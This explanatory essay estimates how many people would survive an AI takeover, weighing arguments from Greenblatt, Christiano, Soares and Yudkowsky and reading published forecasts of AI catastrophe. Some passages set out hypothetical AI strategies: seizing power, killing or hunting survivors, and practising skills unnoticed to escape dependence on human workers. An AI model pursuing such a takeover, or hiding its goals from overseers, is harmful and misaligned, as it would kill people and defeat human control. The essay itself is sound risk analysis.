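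He thinks it is unlikely but possible that an AI would want to kill people. People feature heavily in AI training, so a system could end up with strange goals that specifically concern humans. Another AI might also threaten people to extort something from whoever cared about them.

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%. Treating the causes as independent gives about 22%, so his total of 25% is slightly rounded up. His other inputs also roughly reproduce the death rate in the remaining cases. Without the extinctions, expansion kills about 16% of people on average and the takeover about 21%. Together they kill about 34%, and the third cause brings this to roughly his figure of 35%. The overall average is then:

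Average deaths = (25% × 100%) + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

From a population of 8.2 billion, that leaves an average of about 4 billion survivors.

### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt expects that if an AI had full power and no reason to keep people alive, its industrial expansion would kill everyone. It might boil the oceans, which waste heat alone could eventually do, or dismantle the planet for materials. But he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

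A delay would slightly reduce the number of galaxies an AI could colonise, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep moving permanently out of reach. Greenblatt puts the loss at well under one billionth of everything the AI could eventually use. Paul Christiano, who once led language-model alignment at OpenAI, gave a similar figure in a reply to Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessing that killing people would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wild places or honouring gods they don't believe in.

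The least resource-intensive way to spare people might not be pleasant for them. Greenblatt expects that preserving the Earth would take more resources than housing people in shelters, and that keeping them only as uploads would take the least, perhaps a trillionth of what the AI has. An AI with very little concern for humans might still boil the oceans and keep the survivors indoors.

The AI might also care about humanity without caring about each person. Greenblatt's argument gives reason to expect billions of survivors only if the AI wants the people now alive to survive. If it only wanted humanity to continue, it could keep 10,000 people alive and let everyone else die, much as a zoo can preserve a species without saving the wild population.

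Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. The motive might come from its training, or from trade if aliens it met later would offer something in exchange for living humans. He also counts "acausal" trade, meaning deals between agents who never meet but can predict each other's choices.

He then allows a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, which leaves 68%. There is also perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares much more than slightly, which lowers that 20% to about 15% and raises the 68% to 72%. After a small allowance for AI systems that might not want rapid expansion at all, he arrives at a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity.

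An AI with a slight motive to save people might still not do so if it is impatient. If it cares mainly about the near future, a month's delay may lose it much more than a billionth of what it values. Greenblatt notes that such an AI would also have less to gain from a takeover and might prefer a deal with humans. The AI might also fail to save people by mistake, just as companies and governments often neglect tiny goals that take few resources and are unrelated to their main work.

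Competition between AI systems is a more serious problem. An AI that pauses for a month ends up about 6% smaller than a rival that doesn't if industry doubles every year, and half the rival's size if industry doubles every month. The loss is trivial compared with all the resources within reach, but it could decide a war. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

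### If slight concern is unlikely

Many critics reject the 85%. One reader who replied to Greenblatt's notes put the chance of slight concern at no more than 10–15%. The reader gave about 1% to a suitable preference from training, reasoning that an AI would truly care about living people only if alignment work had gone very well, and then a takeover probably wouldn't happen. The reader gave another 1% to trade with humans in parallel branches of the universe and 5–10% to trade with aliens, arguing that aliens might be kind without minding the loss of humans in particular.

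The table shows how much the estimates depend on this probability, p. It assumes that industry kills everyone if the AI has no concern for people, and it keeps Greenblatt's other figures, including 35% of people dying if humanity survives. The chance of extinction is then 1 − (p × 0.95 × 0.96).

| Chance of slight concern (p) | Chance of extinction | Average share who die | Average number of survivors |
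|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 22% | 50% | 4.1 billion |
| 50% | 54% | 70% | 2.4 billion |
| 12.5% | 89% | 93% | 610 million |
| 1% | 99% | 99% | 49 million |

Christiano could accept odds as low as 50%, but not 10%. He argues that AI systems will probably have messy preferences, and that there are many ways they could care a little about the civilization that built them. The critical reader's view fits the third row. No evidence settles which row is right, because the answer depends on the goals of systems that nobody has built yet.

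### Why the average is misleading

In the bottom row, the average is 49 million survivors even though extinction is 99% likely, because billions of people survive in the remaining 1% of cases.

The same thing happens with Greenblatt's average of about 4 billion. He doesn't give a full distribution, but the illustrative one below has a 25% chance of extinction and matches his average.

| Chance | Share who die | Survivors |
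|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | None |
| 25% | 95% | 410 million |
| 50% | 5% | 7.79 billion |

None of these outcomes is near the average of 4 billion, so a government that prepared for 4 billion survivors would have planned for something that doesn't happen in any row. Another distribution could have the same average but call for very different preparations. For example, exactly 35% of people could die whenever humanity survived, leaving 5.33 billion people in three cases out of four.

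Extreme outcomes seem more likely than moderate ones if most of the deaths come from the AI's expansion. People would fight back if they saw the oceans heating up. An AI strong enough to defeat them could probably kill the rest, and one that wanted to avoid killing them would have had easier chances to do so earlier. The takeover itself could still lead to a moderate outcome, because a nuclear war or an engineered disease could kill a third of humanity and then end.

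### The argument that everyone dies

Yudkowsky and Soares expect no survivors. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if powerful AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. In the "race" ending of the 2025 scenario "AI 2027", the AI also kills everyone once it no longer needs them.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI would have reasons to kill humans. It could burn plants and animals for energy to expand slightly sooner. It could also collect energy from the Sun, but having that better source would be no reason to leave the Earth alone. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze even if the AI did nothing to it directly. Humans who had built one superintelligence might also build another, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them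 forever.

A commenter disputed the last point, arguing that an advanced AI could assign several guards to each person and that this would take few resources compared with feeding that person. If so, R is small for an AI that has secured its position, though it may be large for one that has only just won.

Yudkowsky accepts that sparing people would take very little of an AI's resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he calculates that an AI would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income by leaving a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach the Earth. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which he says Arnault would refuse. His figure of less than a billionth is similar to Greenblatt's, but they disagree about whether the AI would want to give up even that much.

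Yudkowsky argues that making an AI care a tiny amount about people is as hard as making it care fully. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he compares this to a computer that runs an old operating system most of the time and Windows 11 only occasionally. Someone would still have to write all of Windows 11. The comparison works if concern for people is complicated and programmers must specify it in full, but it works less well if training on human writing and behaviour leaves some concern behind by accident, as Greenblatt and Christiano think it might.

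Soares finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to replace humans with whatever fits that preference better, much as people who love wolves have bred them into dogs. He counts such a replacement as death, so part of his disagreement with Christiano is about who counts as a survivor. He also accepts that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, and he isn't highly confident in ruling out a human future in some odd corner of the universe. His argument is mainly about a completely indifferent AI, and Christiano and Greenblatt largely agree with him about that case.

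### Takeover and mass death as separate risks

In 2023 Christiano published separate probabilities for an AI takeover and for most people dying. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces these probabilities, which divide into the following outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most people live | 11% |
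| No takeover, but most people die in a war, terrorism or similar | 9% |
| No takeover or mass death, but humanity ruins its future in another way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The second row is a 22% chance of takeover minus the 11%. His estimate of deaths covers only the ten years after the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The second row would be smaller if some takeovers killed most people after that period.

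The total chance of mass death is 20%, and nearly half of that comes from scenarios without an AI takeover. Modelling only takeovers would miss those deaths. Humanity ruins its future in 46% of cases, and in more than half of those, most people are still alive.

Christiano gave rougher figures when speaking. Fortune (2023) quoted him putting the chance of a takeover with "many, most humans dead" at 10–20%, and the chance of doom soon after AI reached human level at closer to 50-50. Both remarks are consistent with his written estimates of 11% and 46%, but a reader who remembered only the 50-50 figure might mistake it for his estimate of the chance of mass death.

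Christiano's written numbers imply that about half of takeovers kill most people. Greenblatt estimates that a takeover kills about half of people on average. These estimates are nearly equivalent if every takeover kills almost everyone or almost no one, but quite different otherwise.

An unnamed commenter on Soares's post estimated a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. Given a takeover, this implies a 33% chance of extinction and a 17% chance that some people survive but fewer than 82 million. The commenter later lowered the estimates for both mass death and extinction.

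### Remote people and essential workers

Some forecasters doubt that an AI would bother to kill people in deserts, in jungles and on small islands, because they don't threaten it, live on land it may not want, and take effort to find. This is a good reason to expect survivors if an AI kills only those who oppose it. It is a weaker reason if the AI changes the whole environment, because extreme heat or cold would reach remote people without the AI having to find them.

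Finding people also takes a smaller share of the AI's resources as it grows. If sparing everyone would take less than a billionth of those resources, hunting the last few million would take little too. The AI would also have plenty of time. If 10 million people are in hiding and it finds a tenth of those remaining each year, then, ignoring births, about 5,000 are left after 72 years and the last person dies after about 150. Remoteness therefore helps most against an AI that is weak, busy elsewhere or only mildly hostile.

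People are also protected if the AI depends on them. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself. Its electricity comes from power plants that people run and repair. Its chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary skill isn't written down. Engineers learned it on the job, and other companies have struggled to copy it.

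AI Impacts considers how an AI might get the skills it needs to survive. It could try to work out every skill by itself, but it would be risking its survival on abilities it had never tested. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI making chips or running its own grid more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could persuade or enslave the workers, but it would need all the relevant ones, who live in many countries. The argument holds only if the AI has long-term goals and so wants to survive. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without such goals might destroy itself along with everyone else, although it would also have less reason to seize power.

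One commenter complained that this analysis leaves out the perspective of an AI trying to solve the problem, and therefore misses partial solutions. For example, an AI could run only its most important systems, or stockpile spare chips, while it learned to make new ones.

Even if the argument is right, it applies only to the people the AI needs. Suppose the AI needed 100 million workers, including the farmers who fed them, and each worker had two dependants. It would have a reason to keep 300 million people alive, which is below the near-extinction threshold of 410 million. The other 7.9 billion would have to rely on the AI's goodwill or its fear of a revolt.

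Better robots would shorten the period of dependence. A robot that works around the clock puts in about as many hours as four people, so replacing those 100 million workers would take about 25 million robots. The present supply of precision gears allows at most 500,000 robots a year, and at that rate building them would take 50 years. If production started at that level and doubled every year, it would take less than six years.

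AI Impacts points out that robots with hands as good as a person's would still lack the skills. This is a real obstacle, but probably a smaller one for machines than for people, because each human apprentice has to learn a trade separately, while one robot's software can run on a million others. Robotics therefore weakens the argument a great deal over decades, but much less if an AI attacks early. The ability to run without human maintainers is also one of the four capabilities RAND thought an AI would need to cause extinction.

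In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect this usefulness to disappear completely. In chess, a human working with an AI now plays worse than the AI alone. If a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design AI minds that were more varied than people and used less energy. L in the rule above would then fall to zero, and the result would again depend entirely on V.

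### What happened to other species

Humans gained power over other species, so their record is some evidence of what a more capable newcomer does. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected this and other reference classes (groups of past cases that resemble the event in question) as a starting point for estimating the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI). He warned that the exercise was rough and relied on many judgment calls.

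| What happened | Share |
|---|---|
| Species of very large animals that died out soon after humans arrived | 50% |
| Genera of very large animals that died out soon after humans arrived | 67% |
| Medium and large mammals that died out soon after humans arrived | 34% |
| Average decline in wildlife populations since 1970 | 69% |
| Land that humans now use | 50% |
| Rise in a bird species' risk of extinction for each new mammal predator | About 0.6 percentage points |

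Freitas-Groff then divides the human figures by eight, because humans are only one of eight species of great ape and he knows of no extinctions that the others caused. This lowers the extinction rate for very large animals from 50% to about 6%. Dividing instead by the number of primate species, roughly 450, lowers it to 0.1%.

These adjustments seem wrong for estimating survivors after a takeover. Chimpanzees and gorillas never took over the world, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a species does, and the unadjusted figures are more relevant. Freitas-Groff was estimating the danger of superhuman AI without assuming that it would take over, and including the other apes makes sense for that question.

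He estimates the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how he weights his reference classes. He estimates that AI would control about 16–26% of human resources on average. Losing control of resources has been far more common than dying out, which gives some support for expecting survivors.

These percentages are hard to turn into numbers of people. If half of all species die out, that doesn't mean any one species lost half its members. The 69% decline in wildlife is closer to what an analyst needs, and the same decline in humans would leave about 2.5 billion people. But the 69% is an average across animal populations that counts small populations as much as large ones.

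The causes may also differ, since humans hunted many large animals for food and an AI has no use for meat. Freitas-Groff replies that disease, predation and over-harvesting are all cases of a species expanding without regard for other species, and that an AI might use resources with the same disregard for people. But unlike mammoths, people can negotiate, sabotage and hide, and they have some influence over what kind of AI they build.

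### The running case with and without an adversary

The illustrative case has no adversary after the attack. Of the 6.56 billion people who survive it, 1.64 billion live through the famine, and the population settles near 500 million. Suppose instead that a hostile AI remains and kills a steady share of the survivors. The logistic equation then gains one more term:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − hN

Here h is the rate of killing per year, and r is the rate at which the population grows when land is plentiful. Fisheries scientists use the same equation to work out how heavily boats can fish without wiping out the stock. If h is lower than r, the population settles at:

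Long-run population = K × (1 − h/r)

If h is higher than r, people die faster than they can replace themselves, and the population falls toward zero. Throughout the table, r is 3%, and K and the starting population are both 500 million.

| Rate of killing per year | Long-run population | Time until fewer than 5,000 are left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 million | Never |
| 1% | 333 million | Never |
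| 2% | 167 million | Never |
| 5% | 0 | About 530 years |
| 10% | 0 | About 160 years |
| 20% | 0 | About 67 years |

A rate of just over half a percent a year is enough to push the population below 410 million. An AI that hunts survivors is also a shared threat that could wipe out every scattered group. The equation assumes that the AI finds the same share of people however few remain. Survivors might become harder to find as they scattered, which would slow the decline, but very small groups could also die out by chance before the AI reached them.

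An AI could make the result worse without being hostile. If it took half of the farmland and otherwise ignored people, K would fall to 250 million.

A friendlier AI could save many people who would otherwise starve. If it took control straight after the attack and shared out the available food perfectly, 3.28 billion people would survive the famine instead of 1.64 billion. If it also doubled food output, all 6.56 billion could live. But an AI that gained control two years later could feed only the 1.64 billion people still alive, because the other 4.92 billion would already have starved.

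## Reading forecasts of deaths from AI

Most published forecasts give the chance that deaths will pass some threshold, such as a tenth of humanity. They rarely give a number of survivors, so the reader has to work out how many people would be left at that threshold.

### The 2026 survey

The newest forecasts of this kind come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the panels had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Many of the experts do not build AI systems, since they included 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers as well as computer scientists and people from industry.

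In the ninth wave of its survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The forecasters considered two scenarios for 2030: slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers follow.

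| Catastrophe caused by AI by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

A 10% chance of catastrophe is consistent with a wide range of expected deaths. It would add 82 million to the expected death toll if every such catastrophe killed just over a tenth of humanity (10% of 820 million), and 820 million if every one killed everybody (10% of 8.2 billion). The survey has no higher threshold that would narrow this range.

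The median expert also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid. When the Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert, the median was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. The experts disagree partly about how to classify catastrophes. If a false alarm from an AI system started a nuclear war, one forecaster might count it as an AI catastrophe and another as a nuclear one, though the number of deaths would be the same.

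Forecasters considered the smaller "harm event", with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, far more likely. The median probability they gave for one by 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

### Conditional severity

A forecaster who answers for two thresholds reveals much more. Dividing one probability by the other gives the conditional severity, which is the chance that a catastrophe passes the higher threshold if it passes the lower one:

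Conditional severity = P(higher threshold) ÷ P(lower threshold)

The following Metaculus forecasts are from September 2023 and cover the period up to 2100. Each is an aggregate that gives more weight to forecasters with better track records.

| Cause | Global catastrophe | Near extinction | Conditional severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.52% | 0.07% | 5% |
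| Other risks | 1.52% | 0.13% | 9% |

On these figures, AI is about twice as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe but more than 50 times as likely to cause near extinction. In June 2022, the forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3.06% and the chance of near extinction from AI at 1.56%, which gives a severity of 51%. Over the next 15 months, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe doubled, but the severity hardly changed.

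Ratios of very small numbers are less reliable. The same forecasts put nanotechnology at 0.02% for catastrophe and 0.01% for near extinction. These rounded figures give a severity of 50%, but the unrounded ones could give anywhere from 20% to 100%.

To convert severity into survivors, suppose an AI catastrophe happens to today's population of 8.2 billion. If c is the conditional severity, the average number of survivors, in billions, lies between these limits:

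Lowest average = (1 − c) × 0.41

Highest average = (1 − c) × 7.38 + c × 0.41

The average number of survivors is lowest if near extinctions kill everyone and other catastrophes cause a loss of just under 95%. It is highest if each catastrophe only just reaches its threshold. With a severity of 55%, the average is between about 185 million and 3.5 billion. The illustrative case, a 94% fall in population, would be in the same category as a war that killed one person in ten.

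### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also asked about two thresholds, but its more severe one was a population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these median forecasts for AI from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Forecasters | By | More than 10% die | Fewer than 5,000 left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
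| Superforecasters | 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| Superforecasters | 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| AI experts | 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| AI experts | 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |

In both groups the ratio is higher for later deadlines, so a severity calculated for 2100 should not be applied to a catastrophe in 2030. The increase makes sense if forecasters expect later AI systems to be better at killing everyone.

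The superforecasters' 18% uses a much lower survival threshold than the Metaculus forecast, so it doesn't show that they think AI catastrophes are milder than Metaculus forecasters do. The Metaculus threshold is about 410 million survivors, some 80,000 times the tournament's 5,000. Someone could consistently believe that 55% of AI catastrophes would leave fewer than 410 million people and that 18% would leave fewer than 5,000. The 37% difference would be catastrophes that leave between 5,000 and 410 million people.

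Forecasts about nuclear war show how combining the two sets of figures can mislead. In the tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, a ratio of just under 2%. That is almost the same as the Metaculus ratio, even though extinction is a far harder threshold to reach than the death of 95% of people. Combined, the figures would imply that nearly nine in ten nuclear wars that killed 95% of people went on to kill almost everyone else. It is more likely that the two groups of forecasters gave slightly different answers about very unlikely events.

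The tournament's figures for engineered pathogens, 0.8% and 0.01%, give a ratio of about 1%, but forecasters gave them only once, in a survey after the main tournament. The Institute had left pathogens out of it because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

Dividing one median by another can also give a misleading ratio. Suppose three forecasters put catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and extinction at 0.9%, 0.1% and 0.2%. The medians are 2% and 0.2%, so the ratio of extinction to catastrophe is 10%. But the forecasters' own ratios are 90%, 5% and 2%, with a median of 5%. The proper method is to calculate each person's ratio before taking the median, as the Institute did for AI's share of the risk in 2026.

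### One question, six answers

In Metaculus's *Ragnarök Question Series*, the user Tamay asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by at least 95%. Copies of the site's pages from different dates show that the community forecast has changed a great deal. The last column gives the result of the formula for the highest average number of survivors.

| Date of copy | Forecasters | Chance of a 95% loss | Highest average number of survivors |
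|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Not shown | 65% | 2.8 billion |
| October 2024 | 226 | 68% | 2.6 billion |
| By 24 December 2024 | 230 | 57% | 3.4 billion |
| By 30 December 2024 | 241 | 45% | 4.2 billion |
| August 2025 | Not shown | 22% | 5.8 billion |
| By June 2026 | 329 | 30% | 5.3 billion |

The dates for 2024 and 2025 are approximate, and some are based on news stories that appeared beside the questions. The rising number of forecasters helps confirm the order.

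The forecast fell from 68% to 45% while 15 people joined. If every forecast counted equally, 15 new ones could move the median of 226 forecasts by at most eight places in the ranking. Most of the fall must therefore have come from people revising their forecasts, or from the extra weight Metaculus gives to recent ones.

The community forecast is also a median, so a small shift in opinion can move it a long way when opinion is split and few forecasts are near the middle. That was the case when the median was 45%, as half of the forecasts on Metaculus were either at or below 13% or at or above 86%. Between the copies that showed medians of 68% and 57%, the mean dropped only from 60% to 55.5%.

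By August 2025 the forecasters no longer considered an AI catastrophe unusually severe. The same page listed 22% for AI and 23.9% for a catastrophe from an unspecified "other risk", although Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2021) shows that only 30 people had made the latter forecast. An analyst who used the 2023 severity of 55% today would be relying on a view the site's forecasters seem to have abandoned.

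### Inconsistent answers

To get the overall chance of near extinction from AI, a reader has to multiply three Metaculus forecasts:

P(near extinction from AI) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause) × P(95% loss)

In August 2025, 398 forecasters put the chance of any catastrophe by 2100 at 35% (Tamay), and 410 put the chance that AI would be the cause at 28% (Metaculus, *Ragnarök Question Series*, 2018). Multiplying these by the 22% chance that an AI catastrophe would cause near extinction gives a 2.2% risk of near extinction from AI. The same three forecasts in autumn 2024 were 30%, 35% and between 65% and 68%, which give about 7%. The implied risk therefore fell by more than two-thirds in a year, almost entirely because the third forecast fell.

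Errors in the other two factors also affect the final estimate. The middle half of forecasts in August 2025 ranged from 10% to 60% for any catastrophe and from 13% to 54% for AI as the cause. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* quotes the definition of an AI-caused catastrophe as one "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)", which might or might not cover a pathogen that terrorists designed with a chatbot's help.

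The results can be checked against other questions on Metaculus. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) drew 76 forecasters, who put the chance at 2%. If the chance of near extinction from AI is 2.2%, about nine in ten of those near extinctions would have to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. But the same page gives only a 22% chance, based on 44 forecasters, that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million. Both estimates could be right only if AI were much more likely than other causes to kill the survivors. A simpler explanation is that different people answered each question and nobody checked the answers against one another.

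### Long deadlines and weak incentives

Metaculus plans to settle its question on 95% losses in June 2101. Few of today's forecasters will be alive to receive their points, and no one who correctly predicts extinction will receive any. One user joked that the best strategy was to give extinction the lowest possible probability. Another replied that the points will be worth so little by then that even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh them. The reply convincingly addresses deliberate cheating, but points worth so little also give forecasters little reason to think hard or update old forecasts.

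The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring to try to solve this. For deadlines after 2030, forecasters also had to predict what other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. People who were good at this gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

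Predicting other people's opinions is a different skill from predicting events. Superforecasters did better mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute suggests this may be because they are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together. The institute also acknowledges that evidence on the accuracy of anyone's long-range forecasts is limited. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions with much shorter deadlines.

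The tournament's forecasts are also old, having closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They combine doubts about whether powerful AI will arrive and what it would do if it did. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, rising to 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The experts' corresponding figures were 2% and 6%. The higher figures are a better starting point for a reader who thinks such systems are close.

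### Who answers, and how the question is put

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection bias, anchoring and framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys. The tournament had all three problems. About 42% of its experts, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat. Four of the seven earlier risk estimates in the tournament's background reading on AI were exactly 5%. When researchers asked the public, the median estimate went from 5% to 1 in 15 million depending on the wording, including which example probabilities people saw.

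Surveying the same panel repeatedly, as LEAP does, may help separate real changes of mind from noise, but it doesn't make an unrepresentative panel representative. The experts in the tournament gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while those on the 2026 panel gave 10% even assuming rapid progress. The panels have different kinds of members, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

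AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how the organisers of a 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents tried to reduce selection bias. They wrote to every author they could reach from a set of leading publications, kept the invitation vague about the topic and paid people to respond. These steps make the sample depend less on who already worries about AI, but skill at publishing AI research may not help much in forecasting wars and famines.

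Forecasters can still disagree after long discussion. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The median worried participant's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Learning the answer to the best question they found for testing their disagreement before 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

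The two groups also estimated the chance that more than 60% of humans would die, from any cause, within a five-year period before 2100. With today's population, that would leave fewer than 3.3 billion people alive. The worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. These estimates are more useful than those of existential catastrophe for judging how many people would survive, and they show that the groups disagreed about mass death as well as about humanity's long-term future.

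The groups were much closer on a broader question. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. These figures are of little use for estimating survivors, because they combine extinction with futures in which billions of people live miserably.

### Surveys that merge outcomes

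In a February 2026 survey, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The 25% is almost meaningless as an estimate of deaths, because 8 billion people could be permanently disempowered and still be alive. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if "humans as they exist today" were gone. The organisers had invited people who already worked on these risks, so the median does not represent the view of experts in general.

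Well-known individual estimates have the same problem. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts p(doom) at 10–20%, but according to Axios he told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

A low threshold for catastrophe can mislead readers as badly as a vague one. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had at least a 10% chance of causing "catastrophic" harm within five years if organizations and governments took no new measures. The highest average in the published top five was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities.

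In that study, catastrophic harm means more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms. A million deaths is about 0.012% of humanity, and a global catastrophe as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it would kill 820 times as many. A financial crash that killed no one could qualify as catastrophic harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, because it is easier to quantify.

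MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* explains that the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, the highest of which was catastrophic. Their answers therefore cannot distinguish 1 million deaths from 8 billion. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the 10% mark is only a reference level, and that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across it.

A reader also can't combine the 18 risks into one total, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Treating the risks as independent, with a 10% chance each, would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but it would count some disasters twice.

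The 21.5% and the LEAP experts' 1% for 2030 could easily both be right, because they refer to disasters of different sizes. If there were a 21.5% chance of a disaster that passed the lower threshold, and one in 20 such disasters killed more than a tenth of humanity, the chance of a global catastrophe would be about 1%.

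## Deciding whether a disaster with survivors is an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, whether or not anyone survives. A survivor estimate helps an analyst judge whether a disaster would be existential, but the analyst also has to ask what the survivors and their descendants could go on to do.

### Parfit's three outcomes

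Much of this work starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the 99% war was greater than the difference between the 99% war and extinction. He thought the second difference was "very much greater". With today's population of 8.2 billion, the 99% war would kill 8.12 billion people, and extinction would involve only another 82 million deaths.

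Parfit's main premise is that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If this possible history were a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. He thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of future generations' happiness. Other people care less about happiness than about science, art and progress toward a just world, and they would expect the greatest achievements to come in future centuries.

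The argument also needs the survivors of the 99% war to recover. Let V be the number of future lives if there is peace, in billions, and let r be the share of that future that remains after the war, on average. If every life counts equally, the losses are:

From peace to the 99% war = 8.12 + (1 − r)V

From the 99% war to extinction = 0.08 + rV

When V is enormous, the comparison depends almost entirely on r, because the deaths hardly affect it. Parfit's ranking holds if r is above 50%. At 90%, going from the 99% war to extinction loses about nine times as much as going from peace to the 99% war. But if r is 30%, the 99% war destroys most of the future, so the popular answer is right.

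### Objections to the comparison

Humanity may die out long before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. To illustrate, if the risk stayed that high in every later century, which Ord does not forecast, humanity could expect to last only about 600 more years. At today's population and with 75-year lives, V would be about 66 billion. Parfit's ranking would then hold if r, the chance of recovery, were above 56%, so his argument depends on a good chance of recovery but not on humanity lasting a billion years.

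The future might also be bad, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys the ways it could be in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). Some people give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and others think humans do so much harm to other species that an early extinction would be an improvement. On either view V could be negative, and extinction would then be the better outcome of the two wars.

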